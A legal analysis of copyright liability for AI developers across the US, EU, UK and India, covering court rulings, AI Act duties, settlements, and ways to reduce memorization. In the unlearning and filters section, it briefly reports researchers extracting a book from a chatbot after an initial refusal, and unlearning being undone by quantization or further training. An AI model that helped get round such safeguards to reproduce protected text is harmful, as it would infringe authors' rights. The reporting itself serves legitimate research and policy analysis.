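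Szpunar advised the court on a related point two weeks later, in a dispute over a Belgian law on payments to press publishers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers that an online service performs an "autonomous act" when it reuses a publication that the publisher has already put online. He excludes articles that publishers themselves place on the service. A chatbot that fetches articles from a newspaper's site is closer to the reuse he describes, so it is harder for the provider to argue that it merely passes on what the publisher released.

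### *New York Times v. Microsoft* and *Cox v. Sony*

The Times mainly argues that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its articles themselves. As a fallback, it pleaded that if users infringe when ChatGPT reproduces an article, the companies are liable for contributing to the infringement. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal trial court in Manhattan refused to dismiss that claim. He had to assume at that stage that the alleged facts were true, and he thought it plausible that users were infringing and that the companies knew or had reason to know it.

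Under the test he applied, someone who knows of an infringement and materially contributes to it is liable. Less than a year later, the Supreme Court made that test hard to defend. Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against Cox Communications, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were sharing music illegally. All nine justices ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

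In Cox v. Sony, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company isn't liable "for merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some customers will infringe. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the majority limited contributory liability to defendants who induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily.

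Ochoa (2026) says in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected the knowledge-and-contribution test entirely. If so, the Times would need to show more than Stein required. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* explains that, for inducement, the Court looked for evidence such as express promotion of infringement. The Court also noted that Cox had sent warnings and closed accounts. A chatbot provider that trains its model to refuse requests for protected text could offer similar evidence in its defense. A service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial lawful use, and ChatGPT has many such uses.

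*Cox* concerned a company that supplied internet connections, so a publisher can argue that a company whose own model supplies the text does more than "merely" provide a service. But law firms expect the ruling to apply widely. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) interprets it as covering services of all kinds, and Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) predicts profound consequences for online businesses, including AI companies.

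The Court did not review vicarious liability, which applies to someone who can control an infringement and profits directly from it. A chatbot provider has much more control over its answers than Cox had over its customers' downloads, but direct profit is harder to show. The Fourth Circuit had ruled for Cox on this point because customers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed, and many chatbot subscriptions also charge a flat fee.

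*Cox* therefore makes the dispute about volitional conduct far more important. Before *Cox*, a publisher that failed to prove OpenAI made the copies could often still sue it for helping users infringe. Now the publisher may be left with a claim against users. The *Cablevision* judges expected contributory liability to protect copyright owners, and *Cox* narrowed that liability, which gives later judges a reason to read the *Cablevision* rule narrowly.

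### The user as the copier

The best argument for treating the user as the copier is that Cablevision won with a machine that only made copies. A chatbot mostly writes new text, so its provider seems to have an easier case. Someone who types a song's title and asks for the lyrics has chosen the work and ordered the copy, just as Cablevision's customer did, and the software responds automatically. Treating the provider as the copier would also be harsh, because direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent. The provider would be liable for any infringing answer among billions, including those that users obtained by typing in long extracts from the work.

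The best argument against treating the user as the maker of the copies is that the AI developer chose the works. Cablevision's programmes came from channels it had a licence to transmit, and broadcasters decided what to show. An AI developer selects its training texts, often without a licence, and the weights then supply the words. This is closer to video on demand, which the Second Circuit contrasted with Cablevision's service. Justice Scalia drew a similar line in his dissent in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), about a company that streamed broadcast television to subscribers. He distinguished a copy shop, whose customers choose the content, from a video-on-demand service, which chooses it for them.

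Strict liability is also harsher on users than on providers. A student might ask why the taxi market collapsed and get four paragraphs of the Times's wording. She may never have heard of the article and has no practical way to recognise the copy, but if she is the copier, she has infringed unless an exception such as fair use protects her. She asked for an explanation, so it is difficult to describe her question as the act that copied the article. For answers like this, the publisher's argument seems clearly better.

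The developer's argument that the user makes the copy is stronger when the user requests a named work, and strongest when the user supplies the text in disguise, as OpenAI did with its thirteen-part riddle. GEMA's prompts are harder to classify. The users chose the song, as Cablevision's customers chose a programme, but OpenAI had made the song available. An American judge could follow *Cablevision* and hold the user responsible for the same answer that made OpenAI liable in Munich.

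Who directs the copying during retrieval also depends on the user's request. A user who names a web page and asks for its text directs the copying much as someone using a browser does. When the user asks a general question, the provider's software decides which pages to fetch.

Someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop loads the weights and types the prompt, so they are the copier on any of these views. After *Cox*, the developer probably wouldn't be contributorily liable in the United States unless it had encouraged copying or published a model with no substantial lawful use. The copyright owner's remaining claim over the published model would be that the weights themselves are a copy, and that the developer distributed another one with every download.

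## What developers have to do

Most copyright rules apply to AI developers as they do to anyone else who makes copies. The EU's AI Act adds a few duties for companies that build AI models. A developer must also obey any court order against it. Other precautions are voluntary, but they can affect whether a developer infringes and how much it owes.

### Duties under the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, that can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53(1)(c), a company that puts such a model on the EU market needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting opt-outs from the TDM exception. Under Article 53(1)(d), it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers fill in the template in the AI Office's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training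 Content*, listing the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text.

Developers who publish their weights under an open-source licence still have these duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, they are exempt only from the separate documentation duties in points (a) and (b), and not even from those if the model poses systemic risks. The Act's preamble applies the copyright policy requirement to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

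Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. According to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*, the EU kept that date when it amended the Act this year, although companies had asked for more time. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

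The Commission's AI Office supervises these models but has a narrow role in copyright. Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, it monitors whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training data, without checking that data work by work. A copyright owner who wants compensation still has to sue under copyright law.

### The Code of Practice

A provider can show that it meets its Article 53 duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Peukert and Castets-Renard led the group that drafted its copyright chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Signatories promise not to get around paywalls when they crawl the web, and to skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. They also promise to obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs, and to handle complaints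 from copyright owners. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) reports that several leading developers have signed. A provider that doesn't sign has to find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

The third draft of the Code asked signatories to make reasonable efforts against a model memorizing protected content "to the extent that it repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. Communia (2025), which campaigns on copyright, points out that the final version has no measure aimed at memorization in the model. It instead requires signatories to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or,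 for open-source models, warn users in the documentation.

Four months after the final version of the Code appeared, the Munich court held that lyrics memorized in a model's weights infringe copyright. A company that filters every lyric out of its model's output could therefore keep its promise under the Code and still infringe in Germany. The drafters anticipated such gaps and wrote that following the chapter doesn't amount to compliance with copyright law.

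The Code is harder to follow for a developer that publishes its model's weights. Open-source models get a lighter rule on terms of use, but the Code still requires technical safeguards for them. The developer can't run a filter on other people's computers, so any lasting safeguard has to come from how it trains the model.

### Orders against a finished model

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, LG München I prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the nine song lyrics, in whole or in part, in its language models and in the chatbot's answers. Each breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000. An output filter could satisfy the order for the answers, but not for the models. The lyrics can't simply be deleted from a model's weights, as they could be from a database. OpenAI can withdraw the model from Germany, train a new one, get a licence, or find a way to remove the lyrics from the existing model.

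OpenAI said it would lose about 18 months of profits if it had to take the models out of service until an appeal hearing. It asked the court to make GEMA provide a correspondingly large security before enforcing the order. The judges replied that, by OpenAI's own account, training a new model takes six months, and that they could reasonably expect OpenAI to train one. They set the security at €200,000 for each of the two prohibitions. They also refused OpenAI a grace period and the option of paying compensation instead of stopping, because its conduct had been at least negligent.

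The order probably had limited practical effect, because OpenAI had already removed model 4 from its German chatbot service in April 2025 and introduced model 5 that August. But German courts generally extend an injunction to acts that are the same in substance, so OpenAI would probably breach it with a newer model that had memorized the same lyrics. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringing acts so that GEMA can calculate damages.

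American judges have more discretion. Under *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court patent ruling that courts also apply in copyright cases, a plaintiff who wants an injunction has to show, among other things, that money wouldn't be an adequate remedy. Section 503 of the Copyright Act lets a judge impound allegedly infringing copies during a lawsuit and order their destruction "or other reasonable disposition" at the end.

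Section 503 also covers printing plates, master recordings and other articles from which someone could reproduce the infringing copies. A model that prints a novel on request is a lot like a printing plate, so a judge might be able to act against weights without deciding whether they are a copy. The Times has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its work. A judge may hesitate to destroy a whole model over a small part of what it contains, and could instead order retraining as an "other reasonable disposition". Neither order would affect copies of the model that strangers had already downloaded, because it would bind only the parties and those working with them.

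### The *Bartz* settlement

The largest payment so far came from a dispute over how a developer got its books. After Judge Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The settlement covers about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each. The judge awarded $101.6 million in lawyers' fees. After those fees, expenses and a reserve for administration, authors and publishers share about $2,860 a book, before interest.

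Anthropic's alternative was a trial. American law lets the owner of a promptly registered work claim between $750 and $30,000 without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, damages would range from about $360 million to more than $72 billion.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay in four instalments over two years, or sooner if it raises enough money from investors. In November 2026 the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments, which would be about 70% of the total for each book.

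Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and "any copies that originate from the torrented copies". It may keep its scans of books it bought. The agreement doesn't mention destroying a model. Anthropic stated that no part of either collection was in the training data of any large language model it had released commercially, so the parties didn't have to decide whether model weights count as such copies. If Anthropic trained an unreleased research model on the pirated files and the model memorized some of them, someone could argue that its weights are covered too.

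The settlement ended past claims over the listed books, including claims about training. It isn't a licence, and it doesn't cover anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. It also doesn't cover claims about what Anthropic's models output, so an author who accepted the money can still sue if Claude reproduces her book.

### Why the safe harbours don't fit

The safe harbours in § 512 protect companies that handle other people's material. The closest one for a developer, § 512(c), limits liability for "storage at the direction of a user", as when someone uploads a video to a platform. It doesn't fit model weights, because the developer trains them and decides to put them on a server. The safe harbours for carriers and caches don't fit either, for the same reason. It is less clear whether § 512(c) covers a recited passage in a user's saved chat, since the user chooses to keep it but the provider's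 own model generated it.

A model-sharing site such as Hugging Face is in a better position because other people upload the models. It owes no damages if it meets the conditions of § 512(c), which include promptly removing infringing material after proper notice. A novelist could therefore get a download page taken down without going to court, but the developer would still be liable for copies it had already distributed.

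### Collecting and keeping text

Deleting a corpus after training affects the claim over stored copies, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in *Bartz*. It also fits Article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive, which lets developers keep copies only for as long as text and data mining requires. Deletion doesn't undo the original copying or change the model's weights. A developer that expects a lawsuit may have a duty to preserve the files as evidence, and the *Bartz* agreement makes an exception for such duties.

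Deletion also makes it harder to write the AI Act summary or to answer an author who asks whether the developer used her book. As a compromise, the developer can keep a record of every source with a digital fingerprint of each text. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the text, which cannot be reconstructed from it. The developer can later check a particular edition against the record without keeping the book.

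Streaming the data instead of storing it likewise affects only the corpus. How a developer gets the text can also create a claim unrelated to training. Meta won on fair use in *Kadrey*, but the judge has let the authors add a claim that Meta helped others infringe by using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading it.

### Training a model to memorize less

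Removing duplicates from the training data affects whether the weights contain a work at all. It is the cheapest method with good evidence behind it, but software that looks only for identical copies misses reformatted editions. Even software that catches those doesn't help much with a famous novel that thousands of different essays quote.

Developers can also change what a model learns from each text. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans and colleagues, 2024) proposed leaving out a fraction of the tokens when the software calculates the model's errors, so the model doesn't learn to predict those tokens. The software has to leave out the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model will learn them when it sees the passage again. The Swiss developers of the open model Apertus used the method in 2025 and reported that it strongly suppressed verbatim recall without reducing performance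 on other tasks.

Suppose the software skips one token in 50 and the model guesses each skipped token correctly 30% of the time. A 300-token lyric has about six gaps, so even a model that has memorized every other token will reproduce the whole lyric only about once in 1,400 attempts. But it can still produce about 37 words in a row between two gaps, and the Munich court protected a passage of fifteen words. The method therefore helps a developer much more under a test that requires long exact matches than under German law.

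Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee by limiting how much any one training sequence can change a model's weights and adding random noise to hide the remaining influence. Google used it in 2025 to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, and found no detectable memorization. But by Google's account, the model was only about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, so it's weaker for text that appears in many of them.

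### Unlearning, filters and tests

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it loses particular content. If it worked reliably, it would be the natural way to comply with an order like the one in Munich. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models still retained 21% of the content they were supposed to forget. Storing the weights at a lower precision of four bits each raised the figure to 83%.

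This probably happens because unlearning changes each weight only slightly, so rounding returns many weights to the values they would have had without unlearning. This is a serious problem for published models, because people routinely round the weights to fit a model on a laptop. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* showed that further training can also bring text back, with matches hundreds of words long. A copyright owner could cite either result to argue that the text had never left the weights.

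An output filter can help a developer defend against claims about a model's answers. Stability ended Getty's claim over outputs by blocking prompts, and Anthropic's filter helped its fair use defence in *Bartz*. Filters probably stop most ordinary requests, but Ahmed and colleagues got almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after it had first refused. A filter that looks for exact matches also needs something to compare the output with. If the developer stores full texts for this, it makes another permanent copy of each one, so fingerprints of short passages are safer here as well.

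Testing before release affects both proof and the developer's knowledge. A developer can screen for memorization with much less computation than researchers used when they started a new test every ten characters. Running 200,000 novels of 130,000 tokens each through the model once means processing 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the tokens in a 15-trillion-token training run. The software records the probability the model assigns to each correct token, and engineers then test the suspicious books more thoroughly. One pass won't find everything, but it takes so little computation that it's hard to accept that screening costs too much.

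Testing a model for memorized text may create evidence against its developer, because a company that finds a memorized novel and releases the model anyway will struggle to deny that it infringed wilfully. But a developer that doesn't test can still be liable, since direct infringement doesn't require knowledge. The Munich judges also found that OpenAI had known since at least 2021 that its models memorize text, which helped to show that it had knowingly made the lyrics available.

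### Where the weights are

Copyright is territorial, so a developer can avoid making a copy in Germany by keeping its weights on servers elsewhere. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the order in that case as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. But moving the servers wouldn't shield the developer from liability for answers that German users receive. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) also prohibits Suno from offering its model, or an application that uses it, in Germany, regardless of where the servers are.

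In Britain, where a developer hosts its model could matter more. Popple and Acton, writing about Getty's appeal for the law firm Taylor Wessing, think Stability could presumably keep offering its web service from abroad even if Getty wins. A developer that publishes its weights for download everywhere gives up this protection, because each download makes a copy in the user's country.

### A released model that recites a novel

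Suppose a company in California has no licence for a novel but buys a copy, scans it, and trains a model on it in the United States. It publishes the weights, and people in many countries download them. A year later, a researcher reports that the model outputs nearly the whole novel when given the first sentence.

In the United States, the company has a good argument that the scan and the training copies were fair use, because the court in *Bartz* excused both. Its position on the weights is weaker. This model would probably be a copy of the novel even under Lemley and Cooper's test, because the text comes out so easily. The *Bartz* court assumed in its fair use ruling that no infringing text reached the public, and this company has no filter to keep the novel from the public. The company would also be distributing the novel directly, so *Cox*, in which the Supreme Court narrowed contributory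 liability, wouldn't protect it. If it leaves the download page up after reading the researcher's report, the novelist can argue that each later download is a wilful infringement.

In Germany, the novelist can't sue over the training, because according to Reed Smith only collecting societies can bring a claim there over copying in America. She doesn't need to, because under the Munich rulings, if they survive appeal, the weights contain her novel and the text and data mining exception doesn't excuse that copy. Every download to a German computer makes another copy, and offering the weights to German users is a further infringement. She also has the kind of evidence the judges accepted from GEMA, a short prompt that produces a long match.

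The British position depends on the *Getty* appeal. The risk to the novelist's claim is Stability's argument that an "article" has to be a physical object. Stability lost on this at trial, but Popple and Acton think it quite possible that the Court of Appeal would disagree with the judge if asked. The novelist doesn't need Getty's argument that an article can be an infringing copy without containing the work, because these weights do contain it. Pinsent Masons previewed a hearing in November 2026, and Popple and Acton expect a ruling a month or two after it.

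Secondary infringement also depends on what the company knew, so the company may have a defence for the year before the researcher's report but is unlikely to have one for the time after it. If the Court of Appeal limits the rule to physical objects, the novelist could still argue that the company authorized British users to copy her book, which is a separate infringement and doesn't require knowledge.

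In India, the *ANI* ruling seems to favour developers, but the judge's reasons don't fit this company's case well. He excused OpenAI's storage partly because the public couldn't read what it had stored, whereas anyone can get this novel from the published weights. He distinguished the Munich case because ChatGPT had recited lyrics there in answer to simple prompts, and the same has happened here with the novel. He also thought ChatGPT's summaries didn't replace ANI's articles, but a recited novel can replace the book. Unlike OpenAI, which had collected the articles from India, this company bought and scanned the novel in California, so Indian law may not apply to the training at all. It would still apply to copies that people download in India.

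The remedies differ as well.

| Country | Money | Orders about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The novelist's losses and the company's resulting profits, or $750 to $150,000 for the novel if she registered it in time | Injunction and destruction, both at the judge's discretion |
| Germany | Damages if the company was at least negligent, calculated with the help of its disclosed revenue | Injunction is the normal result, and OpenAI got no grace period |
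| United Kingdom | Damages or the company's profits | Injunction, and handing over infringing copies, at the judge's discretion |
| India | Damages or the company's profits | Injunction, and a statutory rule that treats infringing copies as the copyright owner's property |

An American award for a single novel is small for an AI company because it doesn't grow with the number of downloads. It does grow with the number of memorized works, so the company should quickly check whether the model reproduces other books. It should also take down the weights everywhere, since geoblocking only Germany would leave the American and British claims growing with each new download. It should keep a copy of the model and its training records as evidence, and ask the novelist for a licence, which could cover the copies already on other people's computers. A new version trained on better-filtered data would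 limit future claims, but the company can't recall the old one.
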